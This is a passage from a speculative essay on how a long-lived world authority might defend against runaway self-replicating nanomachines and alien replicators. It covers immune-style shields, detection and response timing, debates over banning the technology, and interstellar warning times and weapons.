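No precautions would stop every accident and every saboteur for a billion years, so a regime would also need a way to deal with replicators that had already escaped. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an active shield, a standing system of machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells deal with germs. He called it active to distinguish it from a fixed wall, which is little use against replicators the size of bacteria that may already be inside.

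The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit group focused on threats to human survival, has a proposal of this kind called NanoShield. The foundation also compares the defence to an immune system, and argues that a designed shield would have advantages over a natural one. A body usually needs a week or more to make large numbers of antibodies against a germ that is new to it, and it can't pass them on to most other bodies. A shield that detected a new replicator in Peru could send a description to the rest of the planet in under a second. It could also prepare for replicators that nobody had built yet, if its designers anticipated them.

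Immune systems have had hundreds of millions of years of testing against real germs and still often fail. A species can survive the loss of many individuals, but a shield against replicators would have only one biosphere to protect. Nobody could fully test it before the first serious attack.

### Machines that cannot build without instructions

The easiest defence is to build ordinary machines that cannot start an outbreak. The broadcast architecture does this by keeping the blueprint out of the machines that do the building. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea to a 1980 NASA study, which considered a lunar factory directed by workers on Earth. Drexler's textbook *Nanosystems* (1992) described a molecular version, in which a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions as pressure pulses to a vast number of tiny constructors, which carry out each step as it arrives.

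The constructors can be small and simple, because they need no memory for plans and hardly any machinery to interpret them. The operator can switch all the constructors to a new product by changing the broadcast. Freitas and Merkle chose this method for their assembler design and call it "inherently safe", since a constructor can do nothing by itself.

They point out that living cells work in the same way. The nucleus sends out copies of its instructions, and up to ten million ribosomes follow them to make proteins. But a virus reproduces by giving its own instructions to ribosomes, and an attacker with a transmitter might hijack a regime's constructors in the same way. The Foresight guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend encrypting instructions, mainly to discourage piracy and irresponsible copying. Dyson was more interested in using encryption to prevent hijacking,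 and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses.

Freitas and Merkle prefer central control for safety but acknowledge that local control is more robust and adaptable. If a regime ran all its constructors from one transmitter, the constructors themselves would pose little danger, but anyone who captured the transmitter would be a serious threat. Design limits also restrain only the builders who accept them, so the rest of the defence has to assume that someone has ignored them.

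### Finding an outbreak

Freitas ended his study of ecophagy with three policy recommendations:

- an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves, with an exception for software simulations, which defenders would need;
- continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface from geostationary satellites, to track the amount of living matter and detect artificial hot spots;
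- a long-term research programme on countermeasures, leading eventually to defensive nanorobots and perhaps a worldwide system for sampling land, sea and air.

Satellites would detect only an outbreak big enough to give off a lot of heat, so direct sampling matters more. Freitas calculated what it would take to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. He allowed 100 seconds for each of the roughly 3 × 10²⁶ cells, which would require about 10²¹ machines. At one cubic micrometre each, they would take up 1,000 cubic metres, less than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. They would use about 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large power stations.

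Inspecting each cell once a year can be enough to find an outbreak early, even if the replicators double every 1,000 seconds, because an outbreak becomes easier to find as it grows. If every replicator sits in a different cell, each has about a one in 30 million chance of being inspected in any given second. The inspectors would probably find their first one by the time there were about 20,000. A single replicator would take four hours to reach that number, and together they would weigh about 20 billionths of a gram. Inspecting cells ten times as often would bring the discovery forward by less than an hour.

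The same inspectors could find dormant replicators. In the two-stage attack described earlier, about a kilogram of tiny machines spreads through the biosphere before any of them multiply. If the machines were hidden in plant and animal cells, the inspectors would come across about 20 billion of them every second. An attacker would have a better chance by hiding them in soil or rock, which Freitas's calculation does not cover, or by making them hard to recognise.

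This much surveillance would extend inside people's bodies. Freitas calculated that 100 billion machines could check every cell in a human body once a day. Together they would take up about a tenth of a cubic centimetre, so nobody would feel them, but the regime would have machines in every organ of every inhabitant.

### Telling a replicator from a bacterium

By Freitas's figures, a cubic metre of seawater contains about 30 trillion viruses and a trillion bacteria. A shield would have to pick out the replicators among them, and perhaps among the regime's own machines.

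The machines are the easier part. Freitas wanted research into identification friend or foe, the military method in which an aircraft proves that it is friendly by giving the right coded reply to a radio challenge. A regime's nanomachines could do the same with secret keys. Even an attacker who copied the outside of a legitimate machine perfectly would have to steal a key, or take over a factory that issued them, to answer the challenge. The regime could limit the damage by giving each batch a different key and cancelling any that leaked.

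Because bacteria have no keys, a shield that destroyed everything without one would destroy the biosphere. The shield would therefore have to recognize ordinary life. Biologists have described only a small fraction of the world's microbes, so a replicator built like a bacterium might pass for an undescribed species. The shield could isolate a suspected replicator and monitor whether it multiplied into something harmful. This test would take at least one doubling time, and a replicator designed to stay dormant in isolation would pass it.

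False alarms are certain when there are 10¹⁹ inspections a second. If the inspectors were wrong once in a trillion inspections, they would raise ten million false alarms every second. This might not matter, because if each false alarm killed one cell, and the mistakes were random, the shield would need about a trillion years to kill as many cells as the Earth's plants and animals contain.

A mistake that every inspector makes is far more dangerous. If the shield's description of a replicator also fitted a harmless soil bacterium, the shield would try to exterminate the species. Autoimmune diseases involve a similar mistake. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system keeps destroying the cells that make insulin while leaving most other cells alone. A well-designed shield would require more evidence for bigger actions, so that one inspector could order the death of a cell but not the burning of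 a forest. But the replicators would keep multiplying while the shield collected the evidence.

### The race between growth and response

Suppose that the shield detects an outbreak at mass *M* and begins to destroy it after a delay *R*. If the doubling time is *T*, the outbreak will by then have grown to

M × 2^(R/T)

The table shows how many times larger it becomes.

| Doubling time | After one hour | After one day | After 30 days |
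|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 69 billion | Local supplies exhausted | Local supplies exhausted |
| 1,000 seconds | 12 | Local supplies exhausted | Local supplies exhausted |
| One day | 1.03 | 2 | 1 billion |
| One week | 1.004 | 1.1 | 20 |

Replicators that double every 1,000 seconds would double 86 times in a day. In theory, one gram would grow to about the mass of the Moon, so a real outbreak would run out of usable material many hours earlier.

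According to Freitas, a shield's defenders can hold an outbreak steady without replicating if their total mass is about *t*/*T* times that of the outbreak, where *t* is the time a defender takes to find and destroy one replicator and *T* is the time the outbreak takes to double. If *t* is 10 seconds and *T* is 1,000 seconds, the defenders need only 1% of the outbreak's mass. For an outbreak found at one kilogram, that means 10 grams of defenders if they are already on the spot, about 120 grams if they arrive an hour later, and nearly 700,000 tons if they arrive after ten hours.

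Against fast replicators, the regime must build its defenders beforehand and spread them around the planet. Keeping only a few and multiplying them after an outbreak is detected would take fewer resources, but they would never catch up with attackers that double at the same speed. If the defenders double every 900 seconds and the attackers every 1,000, the defenders gain one doubling every two and a half hours. Starting from a millionth of the outbreak's mass, they would need about 50 hours to draw level, by which time there would be nothing left to defend. If the regime instead kept defenders ready at a million sites about 23 km apart, a drone flying at 100 metres per second could get from the nearest site to any outbreak in under three minutes, during which the replicators would grow by only about 12%.

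Freitas lists three advantages that defenders have over equally advanced attackers. Defenders can prepare, they can concentrate on fighting while the attackers also have to replicate and protect themselves, and destroying a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. He accepts that only preparation remains fully effective once malicious replicators stop multiplying and start destroying. At that point the attackers can concentrate on fighting too, and their targets, such as forests, are also easier to destroy than to create.

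If the outbreak doubles only once a week, a regime can wait until it detects the outbreak to design and manufacture a weapon. A month's delay makes the outbreak about 20 times larger, which may still be manageable. But even with a fast response, slow replicators such as mirror bacteria can be hard to stop if defenders cannot kill them without also destroying the soil and animals they live in.

### Destruction and repair

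Freitas and Merkle expect the emergency services for nanotechnology to resemble those for fire. A householder puts out a small fire with an extinguisher, and sprinklers deal with one in a hotel. Fire crews try to confine a bigger fire to one building, and a forest fire may require bulldozers, thousands of firefighters and fleets of aircraft. The comparison suits a small outbreak on the ground but is less convincing for replicators that drift on the wind, because they can cross any firebreak.

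Freitas designed a net to catch grey dust, the airborne replicators that could block out the Sun. Defensive machines would rise above the dust, and each would spread out a piece of mesh with holes 460 nanometres wide and fibres about one nanometre thick. Together the pieces would cover the Earth, then sink through the atmosphere in about 24 hours, collecting the dust as they went. The fleet would weigh only 88,000 tons, or 88 kg at each of a million launch sites.

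That is surprisingly light, but the net is too slow. Grey dust copies itself in about 46 minutes, so any that slipped through could multiply three-billion-fold before the next daily sweep. To shrink a freely growing population, the net would have to miss fewer than one machine in three billion. Freitas expected defenders to catch up easily once the dust had filled the sky and its growth had levelled off, but thinning the dust would let sunlight reach the survivors again, and they would go back to doubling.

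He also mentions a denser system that could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. This is much more promising, because the dust would grow by only a quarter between sweeps and each sweep would need to catch little more than a fifth of it. But the system would need 10,000 times as much mesh, about 44 million tons, which the regime would have to make before the attack.

Destroying the last replicators could be as difficult as destroying most of them. If a shield destroyed all but one in a billion, and the survivors doubled every 1,000 seconds, they would restore the original population in a little over eight hours. Some would be hard to reach. Freitas estimated that when grey dust was blocking 1% of sunlight, there would be about 10,000 of the machines in each person's lungs and 10¹⁶ inside the world's insects. He thought insects and birds would need inspection or quarantine as they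 passed through the net.

Then the regime would have to repair the damage. Stored seeds, frozen cells and genetic records could help restore lost species if the outbreak had not reached them. A forest would still take decades to grow back. A regime made up entirely of machines might not need the forest, but the planet's human inhabitants probably would.

### Joy's objection and the case for a ban

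Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that an active shield would itself be extremely dangerous because nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. He expected the side effects of developing such shields to be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

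The defenders need not replicate, which partly answers Joy. A shield of non-replicating machines could not multiply out of control, although it could still do terrible harm. Freitas's inspectors visit every plant and animal cell within a year, so if killing a cell takes no longer than inspecting it, they could kill every plant and animal in that time. They could kill people whose cells they checked daily in less than three hours, since Freitas assumes that destroying a tenth of the body is fatal.

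A regime could reduce this danger by leaving the inspectors unarmed and keeping the destroyers in depots under separate control. With a depot every 23 km, the extra delay would be small. Joy's claim that "nothing could prevent it" is therefore too strong, but he was right that a shield that could save the biosphere could probably also destroy it.

Freitas argued, in reply to proposals like Joy's, that a ban on all research would fail and would mainly hold back the defenders. In support, he and Merkle quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalled that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later bombarded London. This is weak evidence, because other causes were at work in the nearly 70 years between the two events.

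The history of biological weapons is more relevant. Joy considered the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing them, before the international convention of 1972, a shining example of relinquishment. James Hughes replies in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007) that the Soviet Union and several other signatories then secretly expanded their programmes. He adds that a complete ban on work with dangerous germs would also have prevented research on vaccines and detectors.

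Joy accepted that enforcing a ban would also require inspections on an unprecedented scale, with a loss of privacy that many people would resist. Hughes, who prefers global regulation to a ban, expected the monitoring to be more invasive than nuclear inspections because a dangerous laboratory could be very small. But he thought open societies would be better at finding such laboratories, since trade unions and civic groups can investigate and raise the alarm. A regime would lose this help if it frightened its inhabitants into silence.

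The two sides agree more than they seem to. Freitas also wanted to forbid foraging replicators, and according to Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler wrote that the construction of anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited." They disagree mainly about whether to develop the rest of the technology, including the defences. Freitas and Merkle present Joy's 2003 remark about giving "the good guys a head start" as an admission that he had been wrong. But in a later talk, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, Joy still maintained that more technology could not solve a problem of managing technology.

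### What superintelligent control would change

Most of these arguments assume a world of rival governments and companies. A regime without rivals could enforce a ban on everyone else and continue the defensive research itself. Drexler suggested doing dangerous experiments in tiny sealed laboratories that would let information out but destroy their contents if anything broke the seal. Superintelligent AI could run many such laboratories without any person handling a replicator.

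A superintelligent regime would also respond sooner. A committee might need an hour to decide whether to burn a farming district, and an outbreak could grow twelvefold in that time. An AI system might decide in a second, although the defenders would still need time to reach the outbreak. The regime could also cover the planet more easily, because an authority able to build 10²¹ inspectors would not need anyone's permission to deploy them.

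A superintelligence might help most against unknown designs. Once the shield had captured a replicator, the superintelligence could take it apart, read its blueprint and look for a weakness. Encryption would give the attacker only limited protection, because a free-living replicator must carry whatever it needs to decode its own blueprint. If the analysis took ten minutes, a population that doubled every 1,000 seconds would grow by about half in the meantime. One that doubled every 100 seconds would grow 64-fold, so the shield would need weapons that worked on designs the superintelligence had not yet analysed.

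If a central AI designed the whole shield, a replicator that got past it in one place would get past it everywhere. Humans are less uniform. Their immune genes vary, which is one reason a new disease rarely kills everybody. An attacker who obtained a few of the shield's machines could also test replicators against them in private until one worked, as criminals test computer viruses against antivirus software.

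A regime could therefore run several shields of different designs. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10% chance of failing to recognise a new replicator. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. To guard against autoimmune attacks, the regime could require two of the three to agree before any large-scale destruction. The chance of failing to act against a real replicator would then be 2.8%, still well below the 10% for a single shield. But the failures may not be independent if the same AI designed all three shields, just as all of a regime's enforcers can share the same faults.

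The shield could also endanger the regime itself. Suppose that it cuts the yearly chance of a fatal outbreak from one in a million to one in a billion, but has a one in ten million chance each year of attacking the regime or being captured by an enemy. It would still be well worth having, because it would cut the total risk by about 90%. But nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the shield, and that risk alone would be about a thousand times too high for a regime that wanted a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. A regime that trusted its ban might prefer a much weaker shield, unless it also had to worry about replicators from beyond the Earth, where its ban would not apply.

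## Whether alien replicators would come, and with what warning

Whether replicators from other galaxies could threaten a regime depends first on whether they could survive the journey.

### Crossing between galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a replicator to every galaxy still within reach. They were mainly interested in the implication that, if humanity could manage such a launch fairly soon, older civilisations could have done so long ago.

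"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and arms. The paper takes the acorn as a precedent, since the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and each can grow into an oak. Its cautious upper limit is 500 tons, based on a design Freitas published in 1980.

Most of what leaves home is the rocket that will stop the replicator at the other end. If *v* is the cruising speed and *u* the effective exhaust speed, both as fractions of the speed of light, then

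launch mass = replicator mass × exp(artanh(*v*)/*u*)

The function artanh(*v*) is close to *v* at low speeds and grows without limit as *v* approaches 1. For a fission rocket, *u* is about 0.04, so stopping from half the speed of light takes about a million times the replicator's own mass in fuel. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's results for three kinds of rocket, where *c* is the speed of light. The last column shows how long one star would take to supply the energy for launches to all the galaxies in that row.

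| Rocket for stopping | Speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Energy from one star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Electromagnetic launchers or lasers at home would accelerate the probes, so they carry no fuel for speeding up. The power would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the star. Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm out of Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine material for more collectors, which power more mining. On their assumptions, Mercury would be fully dismantled in 31 years. With 500-ton replicators, supplying the launch energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the flight.

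Each probe flies straight to its target instead of hopping from star to star, so two or three generations could reach everything. That would leave few chances for mutation.

Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 0.99*c*, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram strikes with the energy of a hand grenade. They assumed that a probe could survive smaller grains and could fold itself until its front measured one square centimetre. About one probe in 31 would then survive the longest trip, so they planned to send 40 to each galaxy. But survival falls exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, only about one probe in 700 trillion would get through. Probe mass is likewise sensitive to rocket efficiency. If the fission rocket's exhaust were half as fast, each probe would weigh 32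 million tons.

Neither problem rules out an invasion. The trip from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 5,000 times shorter than the longest in the calculation, so dust between the galaxies would hardly affect it. A probe might also brake against the magnetic field of the galaxy it was entering, a possibility Armstrong and Sandberg left out to be cautious. Even a thousandfold error in the energy estimate would only turn six hours into about eight months. The bigger uncertainty is whether a machine could still work after millions or billions of years in space, which nobody has tested.

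### Why none seem to be here

Armstrong and Sandberg also reversed their calculation to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached the Milky Way by now. The number is about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 0.99*c*, yet nobody has found an alien probe.

In 1975 Michael Hart concluded from this absence that there are no other civilisations in the Galaxy. As Ellery recounts, Hart considered four other explanations and found none convincing: interstellar travel is impossible, aliens choose not to travel, they have not had time to arrive, or they came in the past and left. Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding self-replicating probes. A single launch would be enough to explore the whole Galaxy, so the cost could hardly deter every civilisation.

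Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that an intelligent species would see how dangerous such probes were, refuse to build them, and try to destroy any that others had built. This explains the silence only if practically every civilisation behaves this way. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a launch would take few enough resources for a small faction to manage it, such as a religious movement or a group fleeing its government. Even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might send probes to stop anyone else from taking them. The rarity of civilisations is therefore a more believable explanation than restraint by all their factions.

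Alien replicators would have to be very rare for the universe not to be full of them already. Kipping treats them as an infection that starts at random in some galaxies and spreads outwards, and finds that it could easily have filled the universe by now. For a simplified calculation, suppose that space isn't expanding, and that infections have been starting at a steady rate for five billion years and spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. Half of space would now be full if only one large galaxy in about 70,000 had started one. At nearly the speed of light, one in 70 million would be enough.

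The absence of replicators on Earth is weaker evidence about a regime's future risk. If they arrived once every 4.5 billion years on average, Earth would still have had a 37% chance of escaping them so far. But that rate is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. If every arrival were fatal, this would be about twice what a regime could tolerate for a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. Earth's history is also a biased sample, because nobody would be here to study it if replicators had eaten the planet.

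### Probes that kill

Another explanation for the silence is that replicators destroy young civilisations. Astronomers call this the deadly-probes hypothesis, and the probes are often called berserkers, after the machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction.

*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) gives one reason aliens might build replicators, the dark forest hypothesis, which is named after a novel by Liu Cixin. According to the hypothesis, no civilisation can be sure what another intends or how powerful it may soon become, so the safest policy is to hide and to destroy any other civilisation it discovers. Naudé presents this as a game in which Earth decides whether to broadcast, and a listener then replies, keeps quiet or strikes. Striking is the listener's best move because the game assumes that removing a possible threat benefits the listener and that attacking has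 no downside. In reality, a strike might fail or reveal where the attacker lives.

Armstrong and Sandberg object more generally that if probes take so few resources to build, anyone who wanted to kill young civilisations could have put one in every planetary system, and hardly any civilisation would escape. Humanity is still here, and its location is not special, so deadly probes probably do not exist.

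This is a strong argument against probes that attack any life they find, since Earth has had life for more than three billion years. It also counts against probes that listen for radio, because one in the solar system would have detected humanity's broadcasts long ago. It is much weaker against probes that wait for something humanity has not yet done. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that would sit unobtrusively in other galaxies and act only against unauthorised changes. They also say their results do little to weaken the idea that such probes are already here, with instructions to stop anyone else from building more. A regime could live safely beside them for a million years and then trigger them with its first interstellar launch.

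### When expanding civilisations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when humanity's descendants would meet aliens. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand in every direction at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop only when they meet one another. No civilisation like ours can arise inside their territory.

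The model began with the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. To produce a technological species, evolution may have had to get through several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would have a million times the chance. Many stars will far outlive the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after today. Grabby civilisations would explain why humanity is so early, because they would soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers.

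The model has only three adjustable numbers, and Hanson and colleagues fitted each to a different piece of evidence.

| Number | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the birth rate of civilisations rises with time (the power *n*) | Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How common grabby civilisations are | Humanity's date, treated as a random draw from the dates when such civilisations begin | Roughly one per million galaxies |
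| How fast they expand | No huge altered regions in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

*Grabby Aliens*, the model's website, gives the estimate of one per million galaxies. A slowly expanding civilisation would be visible for a very long time before it arrived, usually as a patch much larger than the full Moon. One expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after its own light, so almost anyone in a position to see it would already have been overrun. Humanity sees no grabby civilisations, which suggests that they are either fast or absent.

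If the model is right, aliens already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and humanity's descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario, with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting is 1% within 19 million years and 25% within about 490 million. The 1% figure implies a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, which would be five times too high for the billion-year regime if every meeting were fatal. These estimates assume that both sides are expanding. If the regime did not expand, the wait would be roughly twice as long, and the hazard would be halved but still too high.

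Forethought based its estimate of when first contact would come on a 2022 extension of the model, which varies more of the assumptions, including how long planets stay habitable. The extension's results depend heavily on a philosophical choice. If you reason as if you were a random pick from all possible observers, you favour universes with many civilisations like ours, and it is almost certain that humanity's descendants could meet many expanding ones. If you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist, there is a probability of about 85% that there are no expanding civilisations to meet, contrary to the original paper. Hanson defended the original argument. Philosophers have not settled which approach is right, so a regime could not rely on the more comforting answer.

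An early invasion looks unlikely even on the alarming answer. Under assumptions favourable to aliens, and supposing that they hide, the extension's estimate of the chance that they reach Earth in the next thousand years is about 2.5 in a million. A government could reasonably ignore that risk, but it averages 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about 24 times the average hazard that a regime meant to last a billion years could tolerate.

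More recent work has questioned whether expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that civilisations using most of a galaxy's starlight are rare or absent, because an infrared survey for their waste heat found no clear cases. But it argues that machines might spread while using far less energy. Hanson and colleagues also allowed that the changes aliens make might be subtle. In that case, they wrote, the empty sky no longer shows that expansion is fast, and astronomers might still find faint circular borders around alien territory.

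The frontier could also move more slowly than the probes. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes models by S. Jay Olson in which the frontier's speed depends partly on how long a civilisation spends gathering energy at each stop. A slow and quiet frontier would be harder to notice from a distance, though it would take longer to arrive.

### When outside invasion becomes impossible

The isolation predicted for about 150 billion years from now will come gradually. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, distant galaxies are already becoming unreachable, first for slow probes and later for faster ones. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe launched today at half the speed of light can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 4 billion light years away. At 0.99*c* the limit is about 13 billion light years. The same limits apply to probes coming towards Earth,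 so a civilisation that is beyond the limit for its probes' speed and has not yet launched them can no longer reach us.

Gravity will keep the nearest galaxies together, so Andromeda will still be a neighbour when almost everything else has gone.

### How much warning a regime would have

Light from a launch travels at speed *c* and the replicators follow at speed *v*. If they start at a distance *d*, the light takes *d/c* to arrive and the replicators take *d/v*. The warning time is the difference:

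*d*(1/*v* − 1/*c*)

| Where the launch happens | 0.1*c* | 0.5*c* | 0.9*c* | 0.99*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years away | 90 years | 10 years | 13 months | 37 days |
| 1,000 light years away | 9,000 years | 1,000 years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light years away (Andromeda) | 22.5 million years | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

(For galaxies much farther away, the calculation would also have to include the expansion of space.)

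Even a century's warning could be very useful to a regime able to take Mercury apart in 31 years, though it might not be enough to win. The warning times in the table are upper limits, because they assume that the regime sees the launch. Suppose a swarm left Andromeda two million years ago at 0.9*c*. It has already covered nearly three-quarters of the distance, but no telescope here could see the launch for another 500,000 years, because the light has not arrived yet.

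The launch would also be difficult to see. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that humanity would notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy. A regime with enormous telescopes might have a better chance, especially if it watched for stars that dimmed over a few decades, but it would have to monitor about a trillion stars in Andromeda alone.

If it missed the launch, it might still see the probes braking. A probe slowing from 0.99*c* at a steady 1 *g* would have to start braking about six light years away, and the light from its engine would arrive 11 months before the probe did. At 100 *g*, which a 30-gram machine might well withstand, the warning would shrink to just over three days.

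### Arrivals that nobody sees

A patient attacker could avoid even that by sending probes slowly. At a hundredth of the speed of light, a probe carries less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy it would have at 0.99*c*, so its launch and braking would be far less conspicuous. The expansion of space can also help slow a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg note that probes sent to very distant galaxies might arrive with hardly any speed left, having used almost no fuel.

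A cold object weighing 30 grams would be extremely hard to find. 'Oumuamua, the first known visitor from another star system, was perhaps 400 metres long by the estimate Ellery cites, and astronomers discovered it in 2017 only after it had passed the Sun. But an attacker gives up speed to stay hidden. A probe travelling a thousand light years at a hundredth of the speed of light would take 100,000 years to arrive, and its target may become much stronger in that time.

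The replicators might also have arrived long ago. Ellery lists places where a dormant probe could be waiting, including the Moon, the asteroid belt and the points near Earth where gravity helps hold objects in place. Searches have found nothing, but they are far from complete. A spacecraft has mapped the Moon in enough detail to show objects half a metre across, but not the inside of its lava tubes. Finding something the size of a person on the roughly 10,000 candidate asteroids would require images with a resolution of ten centimetres.

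Ellery argues that a self-replicating machine would be too big to hide easily. That is reasonable for a machine that is mining and building, and the lack of any known alien mines is good evidence that none has been active nearby. The argument is less convincing for a dormant seed the size of an acorn, which would need mines only after it became active. A regime could search the solar system much more thoroughly than people have, but it would have to search underground too. Until it had finished, it could not assume that its first warning would come from outside the solar system.

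### Replicators sent as messages

A replicator could also travel as information. An attacker might broadcast a computer program for the receiver to run or instructions for a machine to build. The message would travel at the speed of light, so the formula gives a warning time of zero. Naudé imagines a "killer code" that takes over the computers of whoever downloads it, and blueprints for a bomb disguised as something useful.

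Ellery considers the first of these a weak threat, because writing a virus requires detailed knowledge of the computer it is meant to infect. An attacker on a distant planet would have to study the regime's machines, and anything it learned would be long out of date by the time its message arrived. But this objection doesn't apply to a message that explains a simple programming language, starting from arithmetic, and then supplies a program written in it. Such a message could work without any security flaw if its reader were curious enough to run the program.

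The message does nothing unless the receiver builds or runs what it describes, so a regime could protect itself completely by refusing to do either. If it wanted to learn from the message, it could study the contents on isolated computers, though an AI that read them might still be persuaded to do something foolish. A single authority has an advantage here because anyone with a good enough radio telescope could receive the broadcast, and one of several rival governments might run the program for fear that another would do it first.

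## Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space

A regime can protect itself from a program that arrives by radio by refusing to run it, but it can't stop a laser beam that way. Whether it could survive an armed attack depends on the offence–defence balance, which is the amount of resources an attacker needs to defeat a given amount devoted to defence. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a November 2025 essay that the balance between galaxies strongly favours defenders, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin presented the argument in a 2026 video. They imagine a war between two neighbouring galaxies, such as Andromeda and the Milky Way, each belonging to a single civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has already invented everything useful.

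The argument is strongest against lasers and weakest against small replicators, which Millidge and Wiblin expect to matter mainly late in a war, after bombardment has weakened the defender.

### Lasers

An attacker could turn the light of many stars into laser beams and aim them at one target. Wiblin supposes a combined power of 10³⁵ watts, roughly 1% of the light of a large galaxy. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. Wiblin says the beams would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in a few microseconds. The correct figure is about two milliseconds, which is still too short for anyone on Earth to react.

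A bigger problem is that every beam spreads as it travels:

spot radius ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of mirror

Millidge assumes mirrors thousands of kilometres wide and targets a few hundred kilometres in radius. But from Andromeda, a mirror 1,000 km wide using infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre would make a spot 29 million km in radius, about 75 times the distance to the Moon. A spot 300 km in radius would need a mirror about 96 million km wide, nearly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A Dyson swarm could be that wide, but its collectors would have to act as a single mirror, with their positions matched to a fraction of a micrometre.

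Even with this mistake corrected, if beams totalling 10³⁵ watts covered the whole 29-million-km spot, the Earth would absorb enough energy to blow it apart in about 13 hours.

Light lag, the delay that the speed of light imposes on sensing, command and help over distance, can save a defender. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, then five million years later it could be anywhere within about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance of where the attacker expects it. A 10³⁵-watt beam wide enough to cover that whole area would still be over 900 times as bright as sunlight on Earth, so this change is too small to protect the habitat. But if the habitat changes its speed by one kilometre per second, which ordinary rockets can do, the area is a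 million times larger and the beam is only a thousandth as bright as sunlight.

Firing blindly would do little damage. If the attacker spread 10³⁵ watts evenly over a disc as wide as the Milky Way for a billion years, each square metre would receive about 4.5 billion joules, enough to vaporise about a metre and a half of ice, and a habitat could carry a thicker shield than that. So Millidge is right that distant lasers could not wipe out a civilisation of scattered, moving habitats, though they could destroy planets, Dyson swarms and anything else on a predictable path.

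### Projectiles near the speed of light

Unlike a laser beam, a projectile can correct its course as it approaches. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a one-ton projectile moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 131 billion tons of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal.

The defender has time to respond because the projectile is slower than light. Wiblin points out that the defender can blind the projectile's sensors with lasers and then push it slightly off course rather than destroy it, since space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will probably never hit anything.

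Suppose a one-ton projectile is heading for the Earth at 0.9*c*, and a telescope on Earth sees light that left it when it was one light year away. By the time that light arrives, the projectile is only a tenth of a light year away. A laser fired immediately would reach it about three weeks before impact, and a sideways push of 3.5 metres per second would then make it miss. Even if the push came only from the pressure of the laser's light, it would take about one 50-millionth of the energy the projectile carries.

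But the projectile can dodge too. If it changed its sideways speed by one metre per second just after the light seen by the telescope left it, it would be 33,000 km from its expected position when the laser arrived. To be sure of hitting it, the defender would have to light up the whole area where it could be. If the projectile had a cross-section of one square metre, the same push would take 22 seconds of the Sun's entire output, or about 70 million times *more* energy than the projectile carries. Vaporising part of its surface would push it thousands of times harder than light pressure does, but the defender would still use far more energy than the attacker.

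The defender can avoid this by stationing sensors and lasers light years out, where they can engage the projectile at close range with up-to-date information. A projectile also has limited fuel for dodging, while a laser that runs on starlight can keep firing. So the defender has the advantage if it already has outposts in every direction, but otherwise the attacker may well have it.

If a projectile is shattered far from the Earth, most of its fragments will miss. If they drifted apart at 100 metres per second for three weeks, only about one in 800 would hit the Earth. *Colder Wars*, an online essay that argues for the attacker's advantage, correctly objects that shattering a projectile leaves the same mass moving at the same speed, but this matters only if the projectile is already close.

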